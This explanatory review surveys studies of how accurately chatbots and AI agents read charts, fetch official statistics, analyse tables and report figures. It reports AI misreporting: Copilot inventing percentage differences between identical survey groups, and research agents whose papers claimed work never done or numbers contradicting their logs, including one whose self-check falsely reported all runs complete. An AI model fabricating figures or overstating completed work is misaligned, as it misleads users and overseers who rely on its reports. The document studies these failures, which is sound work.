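The models rarely warned that the image was poor. When charts were badly out of focus, GPT-4o mentioned the quality or asked for clarification in 20 of 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine. None did so when charts had random noise. When up to 7% of the image was covered, hiding labels and other important details, the models often answered from what was left without mentioning the gap.

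A perfectly sharp chart can mislead too. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, made 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one uses a misleading design, such as a vertical axis that starts well above zero or runs upside down. For each pair, the models answered the same question about both charts on a seven-point scale, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". The researchers measured the effect with a deception score:

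deception score = average of (error on the misleading chart − error on the faithful chart)

Each error is the number of steps between the model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is 3 and a model answers 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one, the pair adds 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart separates the effect of the misleading design from the model's usual mistakes. A score near zero doesn't prove that a model reads charts well, because it may give the same wrong answer for both charts.

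Upside-down axes increased errors the most, moving answers further from the truth by an average of 1.97 steps for GPT-4o and 2.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.18) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.39). Axes that left out part of the scale had less effect, adding 0.38 steps for GPT-4o and almost none for the two Gemini models.

Most of the models made fewer of these errors when they first wrote out the chart's structure, including its values and axis settings, and then used this description with the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall deception score fell from 0.099 to 0.024. The instructions didn't say that a chart might be misleading, but the description template had an optional field for visual warnings, which may have been a hint.

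### Checking a written description

People also ask chatbots to describe a chart in words, and one paragraph can contain dozens of claims. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, had seven models describe 896 complex charts from research papers in at least 150 words each. They measured accuracy with a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = 1 − (wrong claims / all claims)

A description with one wrong claim out of 20 scores 0.95. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.950, Gemini 3 Flash 0.947, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.871 and Llama-4-Scout 0.735. Common errors included matching a colour to the wrong category and misreading the height of a bar with no printed value. These misreadings could lead to wrong claims about trends or which value was highest.

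The researchers compared four methods for finding the wrong claims automatically, using 16 descriptions in which they had labelled 938 points by hand. In two methods, an LLM judge compared the chart image with either the original text or a list of separate claims taken from it. In the other two, a model extracted the chart's data and wrote a program to check either the text or the list.

Comparing the original text directly with the image worked best, with an F1 score of 0.91. The program-based methods first had to recover the data from the image, so they could introduce the same kind of misreading they were meant to catch. Some programs also used a faulty test, such as one that counted a single point in a region as a cluster.

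Splitting the text into claims caused other errors because it could remove important words. If a description said that a value "significantly increased" when it had risen only slightly, the extracted claim might be only that the value increased, which is true. The method that combined separate claims with a program found 73% of the errors, compared with 88% for direct comparison.

The direct method still missed about one error in eight, and the test covered only 16 descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge for the main results. Its scores ranked 80 other descriptions in much the same order as human experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

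## How accurate are chatbots on official statistics?

Most of the tests so far gave the model the data. But people often name only a published source, such as a census or a country's national accounts, and expect the chatbot to find the figure. The model can recall a number from its training, search the web, or query the publishing agency's database.

### One request, entered 25 times

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly publishes growth figures for its member countries in the *World Economic Outlook*. For *StatGPT*, an IMF paper, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and other tools for a table of economic growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue. The table needs 56 numbers, one per country for each year. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the prompt and ChatGPT's results.

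| How the researchers entered the request | Times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In the same conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages are probably based on individual growth rates or partial credit rather than fully correct tables, because 34% of ten tables would be 3.4 tables. Either way, ChatGPT got most of the request wrong.

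The differences between the three conditions are less certain. Within one conversation, ChatGPT can copy its earlier tables, so one good or bad table can affect all the later ones. The 14% comes from only five attempts in a single conversation. It shows that loading the report did not solve the problem, but it's weak evidence that the report made the answers worse.

Models can usually read a figure from a company's annual report when they are given the right table. In the *FAITH* test, GPT-4.1 restored 89% of the missing numbers, but the researchers had already extracted the tables and put them in the model's input. A chatbot given a whole report must first find the right table, and if its software passes on only selected passages, that table may never reach the model. This may be why the report didn't help, though the request also asked for "economic growth rates" without naming a series.

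### Explaining a dataset and finding a figure in it

In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues tested separately how well chatbots find data and how well they read it. The researchers were fellows of the US Digital Corps, a government technology programme. In July and August 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini about two American datasets: CDC PLACES, which has local health estimates, and USAspending, which records federal spending.

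When asked for a specific number, the two chatbots were right in 2.1% of attempts on PLACES and in none on USAspending. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer 73% of the time, while Gemini declined to answer 63% of the time. Both did far better on questions about how the agency produces its estimates, where ChatGPT was right 93% of the time and Gemini 88%.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT the data that a correct database query would return, and it answered almost every question correctly. When it had to write the query itself, it produced a valid one only 17% of the time. ChatGPT therefore had more trouble finding figures than reading them, although the supplied data was short and so easier to read than a long report.

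Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez found a similar pattern in an evaluation for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. They asked models questions that rely on public data about education and the workforce. The models were often good at defining a term or describing where to find data, but much worse at giving a specific school's enrolment or the earnings of a specific programme's graduates. The models did worse still when they had to write code.

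A good explanation of a dataset is therefore little evidence that the chatbot's figures are right. Mendoza and colleagues warn that a link to the official website can also make a wrong figure look authoritative. In many of their tests, the chatbot cited PLACES as the source of a figure that was not from PLACES.

### Why wrong figures can look right

Agencies revise their statistics, so the same figure can have several published versions, called vintages. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a small British test of this. In June 2025, two data scientists asked several tools how much UK gross domestic product (GDP) changed in each quarter of 1973.

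| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics, 2025 | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Google's summary above its search results | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |

ChatGPT correctly copied the figures from an old page of the Office for National Statistics, with data ending in 2018. The office had since revised the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 percentage points each but left the old page online, at nearly the same address as the new one.

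Google's summary may instead have confused growth since the previous year with growth since the previous quarter. The four official quarterly rates compound to 3.7% growth over the year (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037), which matches one of the summary's two figures for the fourth quarter. The correct page was the first search result below the summary.

Answers also changed between attempts. Copilot got all four quarters right the second time, and ChatGPT declined to answer on a later day. Meta's Llama 3.1, run without web access, gave four different sets of figures in four attempts. A small DeepSeek model, also offline, openly guessed, writing "Let's say it increased by 2%" in its working for the first quarter. With one question and so few attempts, the test can't establish how accurate any of these tools is, but it shows several ways they can produce a believable wrong answer.

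Search does not reliably stop chatbots from giving outdated figures. According to the OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), AI systems have no built-in way to tell whether a source has been revised, corrected or withdrawn. The OECD cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that outdated statistical series could keep circulating in the same way.

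Chatbots make a related error with dates. The 2024 release of PLACES contains data from 2022, because the figures take about two years to appear. When Mendoza and colleagues asked for a 2022 figure, the chatbots typically looked in the 2022 release, which holds older data.

Even for the right place and year, there may be more than one correct figure. According to PLACES, 19.4% of adults in Wayne County, Michigan, experienced food insecurity in 2022, or 20.3% when adjusted for age. The adjusted figure is better for comparing counties with different age profiles, while the unadjusted one describes the county's actual population. If a chatbot gives one figure without its label, the user can't tell which it is.

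Broader requests allow many more choices of source and measure. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) lists 20 possible sources for a request about growth and inflation indicators in the G7 countries, including national statistics offices, international organisations and commercial data companies. The sources may also measure different things, such as gross domestic product or gross domestic income.

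When ChatGPT couldn't get figures from USAspending, it often took them from news articles or government audit reports instead. Some of these cited USAspending but contained outdated numbers.

### Sending a query to the official database

The IMF's solution is StatGPT, a system that uses a language model to write a request for data instead of producing the number. It works through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another:

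1. The user asks for a statistic in ordinary language.
2. The model turns the question into a structured query that specifies details such as the country, the indicator and the years.
3. Software sends the query to the agency's API.
4. The agency's database returns the published figure.

The IMF says that users receive the exact published figures "every time", which can be true even when the answer is wrong. If someone wants growth after inflation but the query specifies growth before inflation, the database will return the wrong series exactly as published. The query can also have the wrong unit or year, errors much like the column mistakes in text-to-SQL.

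After step 4, StatGPT passes the returned data to a language model, which answers the user's question, according to the Market Research Society. That model could still copy a number wrongly or mislabel it. Displaying the database's figure directly, with its series name and unit, would avoid this.

Tebrake and colleagues recommend that people using an ordinary chatbot start with the broad topic, then settle on a dataset, and only then ask for particular figures. Asking in separate prompts lets the user correct the choice of dataset before the chatbot gives any figures.

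#### Connecting a chatbot to a database

Mendoza and colleagues built a similar solution using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting chatbots to outside software. An MCP server provides the model with a set of tools and a description of what each can do. If a user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018, the model chooses the PLACES tool and supplies the year, the code DENTIST and the geographic level. The server then builds and sends the query.

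Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered all ten PLACES questions correctly in every attempt with this connection. Without it, the model only explained how to find the data. On 19 USAspending questions that the server's tools could handle, the model scored 89.5%. One answer was wrong because part of the government's API was down, and another was only partly correct.

The researchers summarise this as a rise from 18% to 95% across the two datasets. Seven of the 19 USAspending questions were about definitions and methods, and ChatGPT and Gemini had answered these perfectly without a connector. The researchers also tested the connectors only with Claude, so the near-zero scores for ChatGPT and Gemini are not directly comparable with the connector results.

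Connectors can also cause errors. Three USAspending questions needed data that the server's tools could not provide. Claude sometimes gave no answer to such questions without the connector, but when it had the connector, it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer.

### Can newer models choose the right data?

Later tests suggest that models need good descriptions of the data as well as access to it. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 30 tasks using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Each task named the dataset and asked for a single figure, a difference, an average or a ranking. The model wrote Python code to request the figures and do any calculations. It ran without extended reasoning and tried every task three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition.

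| What the model received | Code ran | Fully correct | Wrong among answers from code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Task and metadata | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| Task, metadata and up to two retries with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Task, metadata and up to two retries without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

The metadata described the dataset's codes and units. Four runs selected the wrong data when they had it, compared with 39 of the 90 runs without it, which made errors such as using the wrong population group or measure. The metadata contained no answers, so the improvement came from better data selection.

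Retries helped too, but telling the model what had gone wrong made no measurable difference to accuracy. An error message can show why code failed to run, but code that requests the wrong statistic can run without an error. Part of the gain from retries came from the test's own rules. With metadata but no retries, a safety check rejected 15 programs for importing a disallowed module.

In the best condition, about one in five answers from working code was still wrong. Not all of these contained a wrong number, because an answer also had to have the right structure and unit. In the condition with error messages, 21 answers failed. Two used the wrong data, nine had the wrong structure, four had wrong values and six had the wrong unit. Necula recorded only the first fault found in each answer, so some with the wrong structure may also have had other faults.

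Accuracy depended heavily on whether the instructions included the answer format that the scoring program required. In an earlier version of the test, the instructions omitted how to label rankings and write units, and accuracy with retries and error messages was only 53.3%. With complete instructions, it was 76.7%.

#### Searching a whole catalogue

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model can find the dataset, which Necula's model didn't have to do. It uses more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands, in which codes replace most names. One question is about the average number of students attending small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The query has to select A025280 for primary schools, A041917 for Roman Catholic and A041906 for fewer than 101 pupils.

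The correct result, 13,755, is the average of two yearly totals for all such schools together, but the question could also mean the average number per school, which would have to be below 101. A correct figure can therefore still mislead if the chatbot doesn't explain what the number counts.

In the full test, a small search model first picked five tables for each question. This selection lacked at least one needed table for 35% of the English questions and 44% of the Dutch ones. The scores below are F1 scores for the numbers in the output.

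| Model | English: correct tables supplied | English: tables found by search | Dutch: correct tables supplied | Dutch: tables found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Every model did worse when it depended on the search. The lower Dutch scores don't show how much language matters, because the Dutch questions often involved larger tables.

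A stricter measure requires the whole output to match. GPT-6 Sol got only 10% of the English questions right by this measure, even with the correct tables. A query can fail by returning an extra column, so a failed query doesn't necessarily give wrong figures. GPT-6 Sol selected all the right data for 70% of the questions across both languages.

Many of the tables are hard to tell apart. Some regional statistics have a separate table for each year, with almost the same description. Definitions also vary, and "green energy" includes biomass in one table but not in another. Figures from different years may not be comparable, because municipalities merge and methods change. In 2023, Statistics Netherlands changed how it calculates electricity prices for its consumer price index. A query that compares prices from before and after that change can return the published figures exactly, but part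 of the difference may come from the new method.

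## When do models report what they expect instead of what the data show?

A chatbot can have the right data and still answer from what its model learned in training. In May 2026, the mathematician Adam Kucharski tested Microsoft Copilot for this in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*. He simulated 2,000 survey responses about emotions and labelled them "UK", then made an exact copy labelled "US" and shuffled the 4,000 rows together. When asked how the two countries differed, Copilot replied that they differed "mainly in tone, intensity, and wording style".

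For a second test, a language model wrote 200 statements about career hopes, and Kucharski assigned the same 200 to each of five countries. Copilot again described national differences. When Kucharski told it to dig deeper, it ran a keyword count, which gave the same results for every country. Copilot then offered a more detailed breakdown with percentages, in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French. Correct counts of identical groups cannot differ, so these figures were almost certainly fabricated.

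Kucharski used the default Copilot of a Microsoft 365 Business account in "auto" mode, which chooses a model for each request. *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* (The Decoder) describes a repeat of the careers test with several products. In *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, Frailey (2026) reran both of Kucharski's tests with neutral labels such as "country one" in place of the country names.

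| Product and mode | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, auto | Country names | Reported differences |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Country names | Reported differences |
| Copilot and Gemini, thinking modes | Country names | Found the duplicates |
| ChatGPT Instant | Country names | Found the duplicates |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Country names | Found the duplicates |
| Copilot, "smart" | Neutral | Reported differences |
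| Copilot, "think deeper" (emotions only) | Neutral | Reported differences |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Neutral | Found the duplicates |

ChatGPT and Claude found the duplicates by writing and running Python code. Copilot doesn't show its working in the same way, but Frailey suspects that it only read the text. A slower mode helped Copilot in one test but not in the other, and there were too few attempts to tell why. In follow-up tests that Kucharski mentions, Claude reportedly recognised the fake data but miscounted the statements in one run, and hallucinated in another when the prompt cast it as a statistics expert.

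### Stereotypes or a leading question?

Stereotypes from training would explain why Copilot described Italians as artistic. But Copilot also reported differences between Frailey's unnamed countries, so the error doesn't require a familiar country name.

The wording of the question may be part of the cause. Kucharski asked "How do US and UK differ in their responses?", and Frailey asked Copilot to "look for differences". Both prompts suggest that differences exist, which makes them similar to the chart questions with false premises that most models failed.

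Both explanations can be true, because the question can lead a model to report a difference while training supplies the details. Frailey's labels still contained the word "country", and Copilot added flags, Canada's for country one and Brazil's for country two. Neither Kucharski nor Frailey tried a cleaner test, which would call the groups A and B and ask whether they differ at all.

Models asked to answer surveys as people with given backgrounds, without any responses to read, can overstate or understate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate how far people's politics determine their views. In a large American survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among the simulated people. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found the opposite in two other surveys, where the typical model's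 differences between groups were only about a fifth as large as the real ones, and some ran in the wrong direction. A user therefore can't correct for stereotypes by assuming that a chatbot overstates every difference.

### Testing a chatbot with identical groups

Anyone can use Kucharski's method to test a chatbot before trusting it with a real comparison:

1. Take the responses from one group, copy them and give the copy the other group's label.
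2. Shuffle the rows and ask the question intended for the real data.
3. Treat any reported difference as an error.

Passing this test is weak evidence of reliability, because a chatbot that runs code can spot exact duplicates without understanding the responses. Frailey therefore tried a harder version, in which Claude wrote 1,000 different responses and Frailey assigned them to five countries at random. Claude then reported "real but moderate" differences between the countries.

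These differences did exist in the data, but only by chance. Suppose 20% of all responses mention business. In five random groups of 200, the highest and lowest shares will typically be six or seven percentage points apart. To check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, an analyst can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) built a systematic test on a similar principle. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, 11 datasets with a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each real dataset 100 times and shuffled versions of it another 100 times. The researchers had shuffled every column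 separately, which destroys any relationship between columns.

In both sets of runs, the researchers also made changes that shouldn't affect the answer. They hid or swapped the column names, added irrelevant columns, or began the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes or no. They then applied two checks:

- **Yes check:** is the average score on the real data reliably above 50?
- **Overlap check:** do the scores on the real data differ clearly from those on the shuffled data?

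The second check measures the area that the two score distributions share:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the distributions are completely separate, and 1 means they are the same. The researchers required a value below 0.2. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, about class sizes in California schools, had an average score of 55.8, but its overlap of 0.28 was above the limit, so the agent's "yes" may not have come from the data.

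A user who ran the agent only once could have got a "yes" for any of the 11 datasets. The agent sometimes found a strong relationship even in shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it ran several tests and relied on the most favourable one. It could make either mistake without relying on a stereotype. The scores were also distributed similarly whichever irrelevant change the researchers made, which suggests that leading statements had little effect on this agent. In a separate analysis with a different agent system, swapping column names tended to change the conclusions most.

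The full test takes 200 runs per dataset. Most verdicts stopped changing within five runs on the real data, but the three least clear cases needed far more.

### Tables that contradict known facts

A counterfactual table tests this more directly, because its values contradict facts that the model probably knows. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, made two versions of a football database, one with the real facts and one in which they swapped or altered details such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship. Both versions had the same columns, links between tables, and records of transfers and matches.

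The researchers wrote 214 questions and asked the models each one about both the real database and the altered one. Of these, 61 needed a lookup in one table, 79 needed a join across tables, and 74 also involved steps such as counting, comparing or putting events in order. The models read excerpts that always contained the necessary rows, and they answered without running code or writing out their reasoning first. GPT-4o graded each answer together with its short explanation. The table shows accuracy on the real database, then on the altered one.

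| Model | Lookup | Join | Time and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98% → 100% | 95% → 89% | 95% → 89% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% → 100% | 95% → 85% | 77% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% → 97% | 90% → 70% | 66% → 55% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 97% → 98% | 92% → 72% | 59% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 92% → 87% | 75% → 43% | 46% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89% → 69% | 78% → 35% | 41% → 31% |

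The best four models handled lookups almost equally well in both versions, so they could copy a value that contradicted what they had learned. The gap was larger for joins, where each extra step is another opportunity to use a remembered fact. Suppose the tables have been altered to say that a player is a citizen of Brazil and that Brazil's capital is Oslo. A model asked for the capital of the player's country will answer incorrectly if it reads "Brazil" correctly but then recalls Brasília.

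Wang and Liu's results only partly support their conclusion that the gap grows as questions get harder. The gap grew from joins to questions about time and comparison only for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 10 to 19 percentage points. For the other five models in the table, it was largest on joins. These models already got more of the hardest questions wrong with the real data, so their accuracy had less room to fall. Some of those questions may also have depended more on the transfer and match records, which were the same in both versions.

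Memory can also raise the score on the real database, since a model that misreads the table may still recall the right answer. The gap in scores therefore combines memory's help on the real database with its harm on the other version. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many of the explanations relied on real-world facts. They haven't yet counted how many of the wrong answers match the real facts, or tested what the models know without the tables. A database query would avoid the problem at the calculation stage, because SQL returns whatever value is stored.

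### Restating facts that seem false

Models make far fewer such errors when they only have to restate what they receive. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models by giving them short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects to turn into sentences. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped, and some used invented names. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, rated the sentences from 1 to 5 for how faithfully they matched the lists.

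True lists averaged 4.49 and altered ones 4.44. Even this small difference may not be real, because the judge gave sentences based on true facts higher scores than human annotators did. With a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference was 0.18, more than three times as large, but that judge's scores agreed less well with the human ones.

The researchers also told the models to treat every listed fact as authoritative and not to correct it. This didn't help, as the average score fell by only 0.012 and 88% of the outputs kept the same score. Most of the sentences were already faithful, so there was little to improve.

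The results are consistent with the near-zero gap on lookups in Wang and Liu's test, because restating a fact needs no intermediate steps. The models also knew less about these subjects. The best classified only 54% of the lists correctly as true, altered or invented, and a model can't substitute a fact it doesn't know. But there were some clear errors, such as when Llama 4 Scout gave the correct year for the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, instead of the list's 2013.

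### Famous datasets

Public datasets that appear in many textbooks and tutorials cause a related problem, because a model may have seen the answers during training. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 for this before measuring how well it predicts categories from a table. One dataset, Iris, has measurements of 150 flowers from three species, labelled by number. They removed every flower of one species from the examples and asked the model to label those flowers.

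An ordinary classifier can only choose between the labels in its examples, so it always gets flowers wrong when none of the examples have their original label. Claude gave the original label anyway. It did this almost perfectly on the Iris dataset and a breast cancer dataset, and for a large part of a wine dataset and a banknote dataset. The columns had numbers instead of names, so Claude had only the values to go on.

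Garnelo and Czarnecki treated this as direct evidence of memorisation and left these four datasets out of their main analysis. But a model could also have guessed the missing label after detecting that the new rows were unlike all the examples. The prompt specified that labels start from 0, and for datasets with two categories it named both labels. The categories in these four datasets are also fairly easy to tell apart, which would make such guesses easier.

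*Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) cites an independent 2024 study that found strong memorisation of two of the datasets, Iris and Wine. A chatbot's success on a textbook dataset is therefore poor evidence that it will do well on a company's own records.

### Cleaning a table from memory

A model can also know about the things in a table without having memorised the table. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested models on data cleaning, which means finding and correcting errors. They found no sign that the models had memorised the rows of the public tables, but the models' corrections still depended on familiar names.

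In 190 rows of a film table, the year column contained a range of three years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the middle one was usually correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year in 91% of these rows, largely because it recognised the films. When the researchers replaced the names of films and people with invented ones made of English words, this fell to 18%, and the model usually picked the first year, although all three years were still there.

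The researchers then listed the wrong director for well-known films and checked whether the models would leave the name unchanged. For example, the table gave Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed. The models cleaned the table once with ordinary instructions and once when told to prioritize evidence in the table over real-world knowledge. The counts include only films whose real director the model could name.

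| Model | Changed to the real director: ordinary instructions | Changed to the real director: table takes priority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

A careful person cleaning the data might make the same changes under ordinary instructions, so they are hard to call mistakes, but any change made under the stricter instructions disobeys the user. The stricter instructions stopped all of these changes by GPT-6.1 Sol and hardly any by Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model. They could help much more here than in the sentence-writing test, where few outputs contained errors.

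The effect also depended on the kind of fact. With ordinary instructions, each model changed at most 4% of the wrong cities assigned to hospitals it knew, and at most 14% of those assigned to breweries.

### When prior knowledge helps

The same knowledge can correct real errors. In a table of medical articles, a spreadsheet program had apparently turned a journal's identification number into the date "Mar-22". DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it with 0003-3022, which matches the record in PubMed, a database of medical research. The model got no credit because the answer key contained another date, "22-Mar".

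Knowing what a column means also helps a model when there is little data. In *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predicted numbers in 20 scientific datasets from example rows. Accuracy was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. Adding the column names raised the median R² by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100. Shuffling the names among the columns removed most of the benefit.

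Ma and colleagues then tested what happens when the examples contradict the names. In one task, the models predicted how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. The researchers produced contradictory examples by swapping depth and width in the formula. They scored the predictions in 12 such tasks from 1, for following the relationship that the names imply, to −1, for following the swapped one. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24. With neutral column names, it was −0.86, so familiar names made the models follow the data less closely.

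This resembles Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief has less influence as evidence accumulates. But the weight of the prior varied between models, from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 1 means ignoring the examples. A model with a strong prior is useful when data are scarce and follow the usual pattern, but it may miss a true finding that is surprising.

Prior knowledge can also help a chatbot spot impossible values, such as a satisfaction score of 7 on a scale that ends at 5. *RADAR* (2025), a test of how models handle faulty tables, calls the ability to notice and deal with such problems without being told to "data awareness". To avoid silent changes, a user can ask the chatbot to list suspicious values and leave them as they are.

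Such a list will miss errors that look normal. In the example table, an income of 71 would look as normal as the correct 77. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

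## Are wrong figures invented, or real figures attached to the wrong result?

Copilot almost certainly fabricated the percentages it gave for identical groups, but most wrong numbers are harder to classify. A reported mean income of 45 for 2024 could be invented, or it could be the 2023 mean with the wrong label.

A researcher needs a record of what the model computed to tell these cases apart. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore studied papers by AI research agents, which save their code, logs and results. These agents typically ran for hours and reported well over a hundred numbers per paper, so their error rates don't apply to a chatbot that answers one question about a spreadsheet.

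### 135 papers by nine agents

The papers come from a public test of research agents. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems each, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Most of the problems came from scientists with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own work and set conditions that a good follow-up paper must meet. For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran new experiments and wrote a paper about them.

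An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times. The grading included an integrity check of, for example, whether the reported numbers match the logs and whether the described method matches the code. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents, wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

A paper failed if it missed a single criterion. But even if the judge had allowed papers to miss one criterion in ten, none of the other six agents would have had a paper pass.

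The most common problem, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work the agent had not done. Only two papers presented hard-coded results (numbers typed into a program) as if the program had computed them. A paper could have several of these problems.

A model can report missing work as complete without deliberately inventing anything. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but that program used the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

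Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through all 540 of the judge's verdicts, criterion by criterion. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matches the description and 38% of those on tracing numbers, but only 1% of those on hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeated runs when there were nine.

### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

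The researchers looked in the agents' files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 papers, because the judge's verdicts don't include where each wrong number came from.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A saved result gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for something else, such as another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
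| Not found | No saved result supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files but described something else. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the researchers' checking software had approved. Correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

Some of the six numbers in the "not found" group came from earlier publications, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing but not saved them. The rest had no apparent source, though that doesn't prove the agent invented them.

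The misattributed numbers followed several patterns. In one, a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary) was reported as a mean. The table gives examples.

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| A relative error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the existing method used for comparison |
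| An average error over three runs | The error in a single run, or a different kind of error |
| An error of 0.144 for a model using raw inputs | An error of 0.1437 for a different version of the model |
| A 1.57-fold increase in a type of quantum operation | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

In the first four examples, the agent had probably computed several related results and reported the wrong one. The last two examples are less convincing. An agent is unlikely to have mistaken a timer for a count of quantum operations, so the match may be a coincidence, and the number's origin is unknown.

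The labels also depend on two annotators, both among the study's authors, who agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled. Before that comparison, the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules, and agreement was lower without those corrections. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same. The other five changed to "wrong source", so the original labels may have missed some misattributions.

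### Why searching for the number fails

The simplest automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number, allowing for rounding. This check accepted every traceable number, but also 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, depending on the sample. A misattributed number is a real value, so a search will normally find it.

In a large set of files, a number can also find a match by chance. The researchers altered the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers, for example by changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, and searched again. About 88% of the altered numbers still matched something. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that run scientific simulations, notes the same weakness in its own method, since a number can match a line that prints a different quantity.

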